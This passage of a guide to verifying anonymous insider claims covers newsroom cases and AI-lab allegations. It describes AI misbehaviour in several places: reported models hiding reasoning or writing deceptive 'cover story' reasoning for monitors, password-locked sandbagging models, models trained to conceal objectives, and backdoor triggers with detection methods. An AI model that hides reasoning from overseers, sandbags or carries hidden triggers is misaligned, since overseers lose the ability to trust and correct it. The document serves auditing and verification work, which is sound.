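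PBS (2005) reported that the president of CBS News, Andrew Heyward, had explicitly urged caution before the broadcast. Among other factors, the panel blamed a new management team and the great deference that the people who should have tested the story showed to a respected producer and the anchor, Dan Rather.

The panel did not decide whether the memos were forgeries. James Goodale, former chief lawyer of *The New York Times*, criticized its work in *The Flawed Report on Dan Rather* (2005), arguing that the underlying facts were substantially true and that journalists can often do without a chain of custody. A reply on the panel's behalf in *The New York Review of Books* pointed out that the facts he listed were already public and that the panel had found no proof of the memos' new claims. Goodale is right that newsrooms often publish documents without a complete chain of custody, but they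 need other evidence tying the document to its supposed author, and CBS had none.

### How reporters established who Snowden was

In January 2013 Laura Poitras, a documentary filmmaker, received an anonymous email asking for her encryption key. The sender then described secret US surveillance programmes and said he could prove his claims. The New York Times Magazine's *The Secret Breakers* (2013) recounts that Poitras told him he was either taking a huge risk, trying to entrap her, or crazy. By late winter she had decided he was credible, partly because he asked nothing about her contacts or her work, whereas Phillips had wanted the reporters' opinions.

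Poitras also consulted Barton Gellman, an experienced national security reporter who wrote for *The Washington Post*, and in April she showed the emails to Glenn Greenwald, a columnist for *The Guardian*. When the source asked Greenwald to fly to Hong Kong, Greenwald wanted a better reason to go, so the source sent him about 20 documents, most stamped top secret, according to Gulf News' *The first rendezvous in Kowloon*, an extract from a *Guardian* history of the affair. *The Guardian*'s editors concluded they could establish the source's credentials only by meeting him. They added a veteran reporter, Ewen MacAskill, to the trip against Poitras's wishes, so someone who had not found the source would help judge him.

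The reporters who met Edward Snowden at a hotel recognised him by a Rubik's Cube and an agreed exchange about when the restaurant opened. This showed that he had written their source's messages, but did not show that he worked in intelligence. Greenwald briefly wondered whether Snowden, who was 29, was the source's son, because he had expected a greying official of about 60.

Greenwald questioned Snowden for five or six hours to test whether his claims were consistent. MacAskill, who gave his own account in *Edward Snowden, whistleblowing and the meaning of trust* (2017), went through Snowden's life story. Snowden produced a driving licence and intelligence IDs, which MacAskill thought would have been easy to fake. The next day Snowden mentioned that he had trained with US special forces and had broken both legs jumping off a bunk bed. This alarmed MacAskill because it was the kind of thing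 a fantasist would invent. The US Army soon confirmed that Snowden had enlisted as a special forces recruit in 2004 and left within months without completing his training.

MacAskill wrote that trust ultimately comes down to instinct, and he was impressed by Snowden's enthusiasm in explaining the documents. Research on lie detection gives little reason to rely on that sort of impression. But Snowden also showed that he understood the material, explaining one technical programme after another from the files on his laptop. Final confirmation came when the editor Janine Gibson told the White House and the National Security Agency (NSA) what *The Guardian* planned to publish. Officials asked her not to publish it, which they probably would not have done if the documents had been forged.

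A genuine source may press for speed, even though such pressure is a common warning sign of a hoax. Gellman later wrote that Snowden had wanted the *Post* to guarantee publication of a complete 41-slide presentation within 72 hours. Gellman refused to promise anything, and the paper published four slides after consulting officials. A reporter can therefore refuse a source's deadline without rejecting the source.

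| Source | Proof of identity | What the source pressed for | What settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-delivery hoaxer | A fake badge | Early publication | The watermark, and his refusal to give a name |
| Jaime Phillips | A driving licence in her real name | A promise that Moore would lose | The fundraising page and her visit to Project Veritas |
| Bill Burkett | None needed: he was a known former officer | Contact with the campaign of Bush's opponent | Nothing: the origin of the memos is still unknown |
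| Edward Snowden | A real licence and real intelligence IDs | Full publication within 72 hours | The volume of documents and the officials' response |

MacAskill also found it reassuring that Snowden did not ask for money, a request he calls the usual giveaway of a hoax. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Phillips or the food-delivery hoaxer asked for money either.

The reporters nearly missed Snowden. He wrote to Greenwald before he contacted Poitras, but Greenwald ignored his instructions for encrypting messages because they were "really annoying and complicated".

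### What can a document reveal about its origin?

A memo from inside an AI lab is usually a digital file, so examiners can't test its ink or paper. They can still compare its templates, fonts, abbreviations and project-naming conventions with those in documents they know to be real. A mismatch can help expose a fake, but a match proves little because anyone with one genuine document can copy its layout.

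Organisational detail is harder to copy. One of the Killian memos, dated August 1973, mentioned pressure from Colonel Walter Staudt, who had retired from the Guard the year before. Defenders of the memos replied that a retired officer can still exert influence, so the date did not prove forgery, but it was a good reason to investigate further. A lab memo might contain a similar discrepancy, such as a model's code name that the company had not yet chosen or a manager who had already changed teams.

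Digital files also carry metadata, hidden information such as the author's name, the software used and the times of editing. Newsrooms can often use it to catch careless forgers, but someone more careful can change it in seconds, and a screenshot does not preserve the original file's metadata. Real sources may also remove it because it can identify them.

### Watermarks and provenance records

Google and OpenAI now attach two kinds of marks to many of the images their AI tools produce. One is a provenance record, stored in the file's metadata, in a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The record lists which tool made the image and how someone edited it. The company behind the tool signs it cryptographically, so later tampering shows up as an error.

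These records are easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, file format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes. A failed validation doesn't prove fraud, because any edit with a tool that doesn't support the standard will cause one, according to Google Cloud's *Content Credentials*. Even an intact record covers only the file's history. If someone photographs a forged memo with a camera that signs its pictures, the record will correctly confirm that a camera took the photograph, but it won't show that the memo is forged.

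SynthID puts a watermark in the image itself by making changes across the finished picture that are too slight to see. A matching detector looks for those changes. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. They consider the method generally more reliable than software that guesses whether a picture looks artificial. The watermark usually survives compression and resizing, but the researchers write that perfect security is impossible. They tried to make the main attacks, which include removing a real watermark and adding a false one, difficult and expensive.

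Suppose that half of all forged badges come from a tool whose watermark a reporter can check, and that the detector finds 90% of those watermarks but also wrongly finds one in 0.1% of genuine photos. These figures are invented, although Gowal and colleagues used a false-alarm rate of 0.1% in their benchmark. The reporter would find a watermark on 45% of forged badges and 0.1% of genuine ones, so a detected watermark is 450 times as likely on a forgery. A missing watermark is only about 1.8 times as likely on a genuine badge. If impostors learn to avoid such tools and only 5% of forgeries come from them, that figure falls to 1.05, and a missing watermark is almost no evidence that a badge is genuine.

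OpenAI's checking tool draws no conclusion when it finds no mark. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* is less careful, saying that an image without a SynthID watermark was not made or edited by Google AI, even though it also says the watermark may not survive many alterations. Gemini recognises only content from Google's tools, although OpenAI now uses SynthID too, so a reporter has to try each company's checker separately.

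A photo of a real badge could also carry an AI watermark if an employee used a Google AI tool to blur the name. Before calling the picture a fake, the reporter should ask how the source prepared it and request another one.

### Real files with forged ones among them

On 5 May 2017, two days before the final round of the French presidential election, someone published about nine gigabytes of files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. His staff confirmed that hackers had stolen genuine emails and said the leak also contained false documents. A legal ban on campaigning was about to begin, so neither the campaign nor the press had time to sort the real files from the fakes properly before the vote. Platformer attributes the leak to Russian military intelligence and notes that the authentic emails made the fakes more believable.

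Some of the spreadsheets had a Russian name in Cyrillic in their metadata, which could have been left by mistake or planted. The campaign had deliberately added to the confusion by setting up decoy accounts with false content for the hackers to steal, according to its digital director, Mounir Mahjoubi. An AI lab that expected a leak could do the same, then use one obvious fake to discredit the rest of the leak.

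Checking a few files and trusting the rest is therefore dangerous. Suppose a source sends 100 files, two of them forged. A reporter who picks five at random and verifies them perfectly has a 90% chance of seeing only genuine ones. The forgeries are also likely to be the most sensational files, because a forger has little reason to fake routine ones. The reporter should start with the files on which the story depends and treat each as unproven until something outside the leak supports it. The cryptographic signatures that mail servers add to emails can sometimes provide this support.

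### When does a second source count?

Newton recommends the old rule of always getting a second source. The post, badge and 18-page paper he received fully agreed, but they all came from the hoaxer, so none was independent evidence for the others. A second person may also add little if both people read the same message or heard the story from the same colleague.

Even several real and knowledgeable people can seem to confirm something false. In October 1972, Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein of *The Washington Post* reported that Hugh Sloan, the former treasurer of President Nixon's re-election campaign, had told a grand jury that the president's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, controlled a secret fund. They thought several sources had confirmed it. Bernstein had asked one of them, a government lawyer, to hang up before he finished counting to ten if there was a problem with the story. The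 lawyer misunderstood and stayed on the line. Haldeman did have authority over the fund, but Sloan had not told the grand jury so, because nobody had asked him. CBS made a similar mistake when it read the memos to Hodges. It would have been safer to ask each person what they knew before telling them the story.

The accused company's response rarely settles whether an allegation is true. If 80% of labs that are hiding something would deny an allegation, compared with 90% of innocent ones, a denial is only 1.1 times as likely from an innocent lab, and a failure to deny is only twice as likely from a guilty one. In the food-delivery case, executives at DoorDash and Uber both responded accurately. DoorDash's chief executive was the first to respond, even though the post had not named his company, and an Uber executive said the post was definitely not about Uber Eats and was probably made up.

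A denial can be correct even when the documents are genuine. One of the slides Snowden leaked described the NSA as collecting data "directly from the servers" of Google, Facebook and other companies. The companies denied giving the agency direct access. Official reviews later described a system in which the government sent the companies legal demands for data from particular accounts, and the companies handed it over.

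Reporters get more useful answers from a lab when they ask detailed questions. A lab can easily dismiss "Do you conceal dangerous behaviour?" If a reporter asks whether a named test took place in a particular week and what score the model got, a false answer is riskier, because other employees and records could contradict it. But such a detailed question may also reveal the source to the lab.

### What do two dozen sources add?

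On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people whom Mills described as familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some said the most advanced models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote deceptive "cover story" reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

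The number of sources matters most for the claim about employees' opinions. One disgruntled engineer could invent a debate, but it is hard to see how more than two dozen people could all be impostors unless Axios barely checked them or a single organisation supplied them. Public statements also support the claim. Anthropic's alignment lead had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Still, worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than others do, so the number of sources doesn't show what share of the staff agrees.

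It is much weaker evidence of how the models behave. If 20 people have read the same internal test report, each can confirm what it says, but together they count as only one source about the model, because all 20 will repeat any mistake the testers made. Mills does not say how many of her sources supported the claim about hidden reasoning, how many had seen it in a test, or how many had heard about it from colleagues. Readers also cannot tell how many sources came from each of the two companies, although she does say that some of those who described the debates were outsiders.

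Neither company's reply, as Mills quotes it, addresses the claim about deceptive reasoning. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might hold back even if that hurt its own interests.

Axios could have told readers more without naming anyone, for instance that four current employees had read the test results or that a reporter had seen the results. Readers could then have judged how much of the story rested on first-hand knowledge, though the companies would also have had fewer people to suspect.

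## What became of anonymous insider claims about AI models?

Some people who say they work for AI companies post their allegations online instead of taking them to a reporter. Nobody checks the author before the post appears, but thousands of readers can then check the claim, and a few of them know how to test a model. Enough time has passed since anonymous posts about Meta, Huawei and OpenAI to see how each allegation held up.

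### Llama 4

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two language models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, for anyone to download. The next day, someone claiming to be a researcher in Meta's generative AI group wrote about the release on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum with many users in North America. The poster wrote that the model still trailed the best open models after repeated training, and that company leaders had suggested mixing the test sets of several benchmarks into its post-training. Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models, and post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being any better at new ones.

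In the translation quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the author accused the leaders of suggesting this but did not say whether anyone had done it. The simpler rumour that spread on Reddit and X was that Meta had trained on the test sets.

The author offered very little proof of working at Meta. They wrote that they had submitted their resignation and asked the company to leave their name off the model's technical report. Nobody can confirm a resignation without a name, and being absent from the report's author list isn't evidence of working at Meta, because almost everyone is absent from it.

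They had also heard that Meta's vice-president of AI had resigned for the same reason. Joelle Pineau, the vice-president for AI research, had announced her departure the week before. But VentureBeat noted that she worked in a separate research organisation, thanked her managers warmly and promoted the Llama 4 release that weekend. Departing executives are often polite, so this does not disprove the rumour, but her departure was public, so knowing about it did not show inside access. The model's troubles were public too. Huang and Palazzolo note in *Llama 4's Rocky Debut* that their news site, The Information, had reported the day before the release that Meta had hit snags.

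Because Meta had published the models, outsiders could run their own tests. One user reported that Maverick scored 16% on a set of 225 coding tasks, well below older models of similar size. One would expect such a score if Meta had trained on the benchmarks it advertised, but also if the model was mediocre or the user's hosting service had set it up badly, so the result did little to support the allegation.

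Meanwhile, researchers reading Meta's fine print found that the company had entered an "experimental chat version" of Maverick on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. This version, which took second place, was tuned for conversation and unavailable for the public to download. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called the published comparison "fake", although he thought the released model was "quite smart". According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules, but LMArena changed its policy and said that Meta should have been clearer.

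Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied the anonymous author's claim about test sets, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He blamed the uneven results on services that had not finished setting up the models. About LMArena, a spokesperson said only that Meta experiments with "all types of custom variants", a practice the anonymous author had not mentioned.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had "fudged" Llama 4's scores slightly, picking a different model for each test to make the numbers look better, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His remarks support the charge that Meta presented its scores misleadingly, and they extend it from one leaderboard to several benchmarks. They do not support the claim about test sets, because a company can inflate its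 scores by entering whichever version does best on each test, without having trained any version on the questions.

LeCun's account is much better evidence than an unsigned post, because his name and position are certain and a false statement could damage his reputation. But he was a research scientist outside the group that built Llama 4, so he may have been passing on what colleagues told him. He was also leaving to start his own company, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes an interview full of complaints about Meta's AI operation.

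Nobody has publicly established whether test questions entered the training data, whether any leader suggested it, or whether the author worked at Meta.

### Huawei's Pangu models

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Four days later an analysis appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub under the name HonestAGI. It accused Huawei of enlarging Qwen2.5-14B, a model from its competitor Alibaba, training it further, and presenting the result as a model it had built from scratch.

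An anonymous letter followed on 6 July, also on GitHub, titled *盘古之殇*, roughly "The Tragedy of Pangu". Its author claimed to work on Pangu at Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research division, and made much broader accusations than HonestAGI. The author alleged that a rival group at the lab had built an earlier 135-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B, then Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B, and later a 718-billion-parameter model from a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The author wrote that their own team had trained its latest large models honestly.

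#### What the office details proved

The letter opens with five numbered paragraphs of workplace detail, which the author offered as proof of identity. They name current and former managers and describe the division's military-style structure and long working trips to Huawei's research centre in Suzhou. The table sorts some of these details, and one from later in the letter, by who could have known them.

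| Detail in the letter | Who could have known it |
|---|---|
| Names of the lab's directors | Anyone who reads the lab's papers |
| Nicknames that colleagues used for them | Staff, former staff and their friends |
| The division's name, "Fourth Field Army", and the numbers of its "columns" | Many Huawei staff and former staff |
| European-style buildings and a steep slope at the Suzhou entrance | Visitors, or anyone who finds photographs |
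| A change of office building, and crayfish at one Saturday tea | People who worked there at the time |
| The model's early code name, "Pangu Zhizi" | Staff who had heard of or tried the internal version |
| The old 135-billion model had 107 layers and its replacement had 82 | People who had seen both models' settings, or had heard about them |

A reader without a contact at Huawei could check only the directors' names and the buildings, which an impostor could also look up. A hoaxer could also have invented the crayfish, though it may persuade readers because it seems too trivial to make up. These details become useful when a recipient can show them to someone who worked there, much as Newton showed the food-delivery paper to a former engineer. The letter's writer seems to have understood this, and asked colleagues to compare the letter with their own memories.

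Even if former colleagues confirmed everything, they would have shown only that the author had worked at Huawei or knew someone who had. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5,000 people knew the unit names and the Suzhou offices, and 50 of them had seen how the rival group trained its models. Those details would help separate the 5,000 from everyone else, but not pick out the 50. The author also listed competitors that former members of the team had joined, including DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, so people outside Huawei with reasons to embarrass it could have known the same things.

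Two details are better evidence of access because they bear directly on the allegation: the layer counts and the author's statement that the code for the new 135-billion-parameter model still used the name Qwen. But the author published no files, saying they feared Huawei's information security staff would catch them, and acknowledged that part of the account came from colleagues. They also had an interest in the story, in which they praise their own team and blame its rival.

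Such details are risky for a real employee. Huawei could have drawn up a short list of suspects by checking its records for people who had made the trips, moved between buildings and signed some of the technical reports, as the author claimed to have done. In a later update, the author wrote that they were safe for the moment but that the company seemed to be investigating and collecting names.

#### Did the fingerprint hold up?

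HonestAGI's identity was uncertain as well. The analyst claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, Xinyue Zhang reported in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (2025). The version of the paper titled *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) lists six names from an "Honest AGI Community". Several entries in its bibliography have garbled titles or misspelled author names, a common result of letting a chatbot write references. A recipient who judged the paper by its appearance might have dismissed it, but anyone could download both models and repeat the comparison.

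Each layer of these models contains four attention matrices, tables of numbers that help the model decide which earlier words matter for the next one. The analysts measured how widely the numbers in each matrix are spread, using the standard deviation, and tracked that spread from the first layer to the last. They then calculated the correlation between two models' curves, or how closely they rise and fall together, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

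Yoon and colleagues also tried the method on models with a known history. The curves stayed almost the same when the chip company Nvidia fine-tuned a Llama model, and remained similar when Alibaba converted one of its own small models into a mixture of experts, the design Pangu Pro MoE uses. These checks made the accusation plausible but did not show how often unrelated models would match by chance. Pangu Pro MoE and the model it was allegedly copied from both have 48 layers, so the method reduces billions of parameters to 192 numbers per model. Scores for pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which makes it hard to say what score would prove copying. Commenters on Chinese forums objected that standard deviations were not enough evidence, and even the letter's author conceded that the analysis might be too weak.

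HonestAGI had also found a line in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This is evidence about the code, not the model's parameters. A company can use another's open-source code to run a model it trained itself, and the licence may require it to keep the copyright notice.

Huawei gave that explanation on 5 July, saying that some of its code followed common open-source practice, with the proper licences and notices. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, it also said that it had trained Pangu Pro MoE from scratch on its own Ascend chips, not by continuing to train another provider's model. The statement came a day before the letter, so it answered only the fingerprint analysis.

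In August, Ruichong Zhang (2025) published a stronger test in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, a Tsinghua University study that compared the models' parameters directly. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers. Someone who copies a model can disguise it by shuffling the positions in those lists, provided they shuffle the rest of the model to match. Zhang took the 101,486 tokens that Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B have in common and calculated the rotation that best lined up one model's lists with the other's. That rotation should look random if the models are unrelated, and like a plain shuffle if one is a disguised copy.

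A perfect shuffle would have scored 5,120, the length of each list, and the two models scored 3,862. To find the probability of such a match by chance, Zhang used an approximate upper limit:

*p* ≤ *n*! × exp(−*c*²/2)

Here *c* is the score and *n* is the length of the lists. The factor *n*! (*n* factorial) is the number of possible shuffles and corrects for having picked the best one. For lists of this length, only scores above about 280 are surprising. For a score of 3,862, the formula gives a probability below 1 in 10³'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Zhang warns that rounding errors could change the exponent a great deal, though the result would still be far beyond what chance could explain.

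The controls make the match between Pangu and Qwen convincing. The method found no match between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large models from different companies, but it did match models that their developers had openly derived from one another. Zhang also trained small models from two random starting points on two sets of data. Models with the same starting point matched even when their data differed, while models that shared only their data did not. Similar training data therefore cannot explain the match between Pangu and Qwen.

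The calculation gives the same result whichever model came first, so Zhang used the release dates to infer which company had copied. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B about nine months before Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, and Zhang concluded that Huawei had reused Qwen's parameters. This contradicts Huawei's statement that it trained the model from scratch, and means that HonestAGI was right despite its crude method.

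The letter's author deserves less credit for this, because HonestAGI had published the same accusation two days earlier. Zhang did not test the letter's new claims about the 135-billion and 718-billion models. The author also said colleagues had told them that staff deliberately trained on bad data to hide the copying. Comparing parameters could not confirm that, or show which managers knew about the copying. Nobody has publicly confirmed who wrote the letter.

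### The Q* documents

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he returned within days. On 22 November Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The sources linked the warning to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve mathematical problems at about the level of a schoolchild. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who reportedly wrote it did not respond.

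An unsigned text from the anonymous forum 4chan then circulated, and some readers took it for the letter in the Reuters story. Its author made the far more alarming claim that an OpenAI model had decrypted, without the key, a message protected with AES-192, a version of the encryption standard that banks and governments use. The model had supposedly also proposed an attack on MD5, an older method for producing short digital fingerprints of files.

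The text had blacked-out names and no signature, so it offered no proof of identity. Its reference to Project TUNDRA and "Tau analysis" impressed some readers. TUNDRA was a real project at the US National Security Agency that had studied a statistical technique for attacking codes of this kind. But *Der Spiegel* had described it in 2014, using documents from Edward Snowden, and anyone could have found the name with a search engine.

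A person with access to such a model could have proved the claim to a stranger. The stranger would encrypt a random sentence and publish the result, and the person would reply with the original sentence. The supposed attack on MD5 would have been just as easy to demonstrate, because the text gave its complexity as about 2⁴², or 4.4 trillion. If that means 4.4 trillion trial calculations, a good graphics card could finish them in about a minute. An employee who had only a copy of a memo could not have given either demonstration, so the lack of one does not prove that the text was fake. But it left readers with no evidence for the claim beyond the text itself.

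OpenAI's reply to the press reports was vague. Reuters learned of an internal message that mentioned Q* and the letter, but a spokesperson said the message had only alerted staff to news stories and did not comment on their accuracy. When The Verge asked Altman about Q* later that month, he declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak". His wording suggested that the project existed, but it did not support the story about encryption.

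Later reporting made the real project look much less mysterious. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning method called Strawberry, formerly known as Q*. In September the company released o1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. No one has produced evidence that an OpenAI model broke AES in 2023.

The staff letter is still in dispute. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's review, which found that Altman's dismissal did not result from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Two months later Helen Toner, a former board member, said under her own name that the directors had stopped trusting Altman because he withheld information from them. Her account and the review are evidence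 that Q* did not cause the dismissal, but neither rules out that a researcher wrote a letter. A real letter about mathematics would still not make the 4chan text authentic.

### How the checkable parts were settled

| Case | Anonymous allegation | What others established | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Leaders suggested training on test sets | Meta used different versions for different benchmarks | Meta's fine print and LeCun's interview |
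| Pangu | Huawei relabelled models from Alibaba and DeepSeek | Pangu Pro MoE reuses Qwen2.5-14B's parameters | Ruichong Zhang's test |
| Q* text | A model broke AES-192 | OpenAI had a reasoning project called Q* | Press reports and Altman's remark |

No one has publicly confirmed the identity of any of the three anonymous authors, but people made progress on their claims without that confirmation. Researchers read Meta's small print, Ruichong Zhang compared two downloaded models, and LeCun and Toner spoke under their own names.

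For Llama 4 and Q*, others established something close to the allegation but different from it, and many people treated it as confirmation. Recipients can guard against this by writing down the exact claim before they look for support. This keeps "Meta trained on test sets" separate from "Meta entered a special version on a leaderboard", even though both are about cheating on benchmarks.

The Pangu allegation got the clearest answer because Huawei had published the model's parameters, which let an outsider with a personal computer test them. OpenAI had released nothing from Q* in November 2023, so outsiders could only compare one unnamed source with another.

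## Can the claim be tested without trusting the person?

The parameters of Huawei's Pangu models were public, so people didn't need to identify the author of the letter about the models to find out whether Huawei had reused a competitor's model. Whether a recipient can test another allegation this way depends on what evidence would settle it and who holds that evidence. The allegations in this table are invented.

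| Allegation | What would settle it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives worse legal advice to users who mention that they are tenants | Queries to the public model | Anyone with an account |
| A model has a secret trigger, but the claimant does not know the wording | The model's weights, another name for its parameters | Anyone, if the lab has published them; otherwise the lab |
| Managers put the questions from a safety test into the training data | Training data and logs | The lab, and officials who can demand them |
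| A model still in development hides its reasoning from the staff who monitor it | Access to the unreleased model or its saved transcripts | The lab and any evaluators it invites |

One story may need several of these, so a recipient can split it up and start with the parts that outsiders can test.

### Turning an allegation into a prediction

Suppose a claimant alleges that a lab trained its coding model to leave security holes in software for a competitor. A researcher can't test the story in that form, because every coding model sometimes writes insecure code. The researcher has to press for details until the allegation becomes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

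1. **The exact trigger.** A trigger is an input or condition that supposedly switches a hidden behaviour on. Here it is the competitor's name in the request. The claimant should also specify the version of the model, and whether the trigger works on the website, through the programming interface or both.
2. **The expected behaviour.** The model leaves out the check that stops one customer from reading another's records, in about 30% of the programs it writes.
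3. **Control prompts.** The researcher sends the same requests with a different company's name, and again with no name. The researcher should write the requests, since a claimant could pick ones that produce holes whatever the name.
4. **A result fixed in advance.** Before running anything, the researcher writes down the number of trials and how many holes would count as support.
5. **Blind grading.** A colleague removes the company names from the finished programs and shuffles them, so that the graders do not know which ones came from prompts with the trigger.

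The trigger must not contain instructions for the behavior it is meant to reveal, because a model that follows them may only be doing what the user asked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute experiment on models that did badly in tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password could not include any information or directions that would help with the task. It also had to raise the model's score on at least one test by 10 percentage points or more, and the gain had to be statistically significant with 100 questions.

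### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the model leaves the hole in 1% of programs without the trigger. In 50 trials with the trigger, the researcher should expect about 15 holes if the claimant is right and 0.5 if the trigger does nothing. The researcher might decide beforehand that five or more holes would support the allegation. The test would then give the wrong answer less than once in 5,000 attempts in either case.

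Fifty trials are far too few for a rare behaviour. If the trigger works only 1% of the time, and the hole never appears without it, the probability that 50 trials show nothing is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

The researcher would therefore miss a real behaviour about 61% of the time. To rule out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the researcher needs enough clean trials, *n*, that a behaviour with that rate would have less than a 5% chance of staying out of sight:

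0.99ⁿ < 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ 299.

The number of clean trials needed to rule out a given fault rate is roughly 3 divided by that rate, so ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials. Showing that a trigger makes a fault slightly more common is even harder. If the trigger raises the rate from 1% to 2%, the researcher needs about 2,300 trials with it and another 2,300 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

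The trials also need to differ. A model may answer the same request almost identically every time, so 300 repeats of one request are poor evidence about others. A clean result covers only the trigger that the researcher tried. If a claimant predicted holes in 30% of trials and 50 varied trials produce none, the prediction was wrong for that model and that wording, but the claimant may have misremembered a word of the trigger.

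### How well do auditors do without a tip?

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to identify the objective. It was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the designers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. Those teams could examine the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could only send prompts, as a customer would. Four teams and one model are a small sample, but the result suggests that access mattered.

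Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger collection of models to practise on. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, to each have one of 14 odd behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit to it. An automated investigator, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

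With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used another model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the target then continued without the usual chat format. Tools that read a model's internal activity did worse overall than the best prompting tools, even though they require access that outsiders rarely have. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target, averaging 51.3% across tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. A stronger investigator would probably do better today.

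Some versions gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat alone. Someone with a tip could have checked it in minutes by submitting the same weak essay under two job descriptions. A real insider can supply the right hypothesis, which Sheshadri and colleagues point out is hard to think of but easy to check.

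The password experiment shows the value of a tip even more clearly. A "red team" at the institute prepared five models, two that were sandbagging (concealing what they could do) and three harmless decoys. It also gave models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A "blue team" spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three decoys.

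The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and it classified two of them correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved harmless models as well. Taylor and colleagues caution that one blue team and so few models cannot yield reliable detection rates. Still, anyone who knew the password could have exposed a sandbagger by running the test with and without it.

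### Searching the weights for an unknown trigger

A claimant may know that a model has a backdoor without knowing the phrase that triggers it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, to act in a certain way when a particular phrase appears. Researchers who have the model's weights can search for that phrase.

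Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models tend to memorise the training examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how closely the model's response to each one matches the pattern produced by known triggers. According to the trade site AI News, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would also raise none about one time in 18. The scanner works best on fixed phrases and, according to The Hacker News (2026), does not work on proprietary models.

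In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for hidden behaviour without relying on memorised text. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model should not learn the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on new prompts and look for those where the models' internal activity differs most.

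In one test, Haselhorst and colleagues trained the suspect model to quote Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. On prompts that triggered the quotation, one measure of the gap averaged 204 standard deviations above its normal level. On prompts that nearly triggered it, the measure averaged 3.7, still enough for an auditor to see roughly where to look. The researchers also tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation, so a scan that finds nothing does not show that a model has no backdoor.

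### Is the interface serving the right model?

Researchers often reach a model through another company's service, which may not be running the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested whether answers from such services could plausibly have come from the same model as answers from authentic copies. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models failed. Failing does not prove fraud, because companies often compress a model to save money. The test typically caught an altered model about 77% of the time, using around ten answers per prompt.

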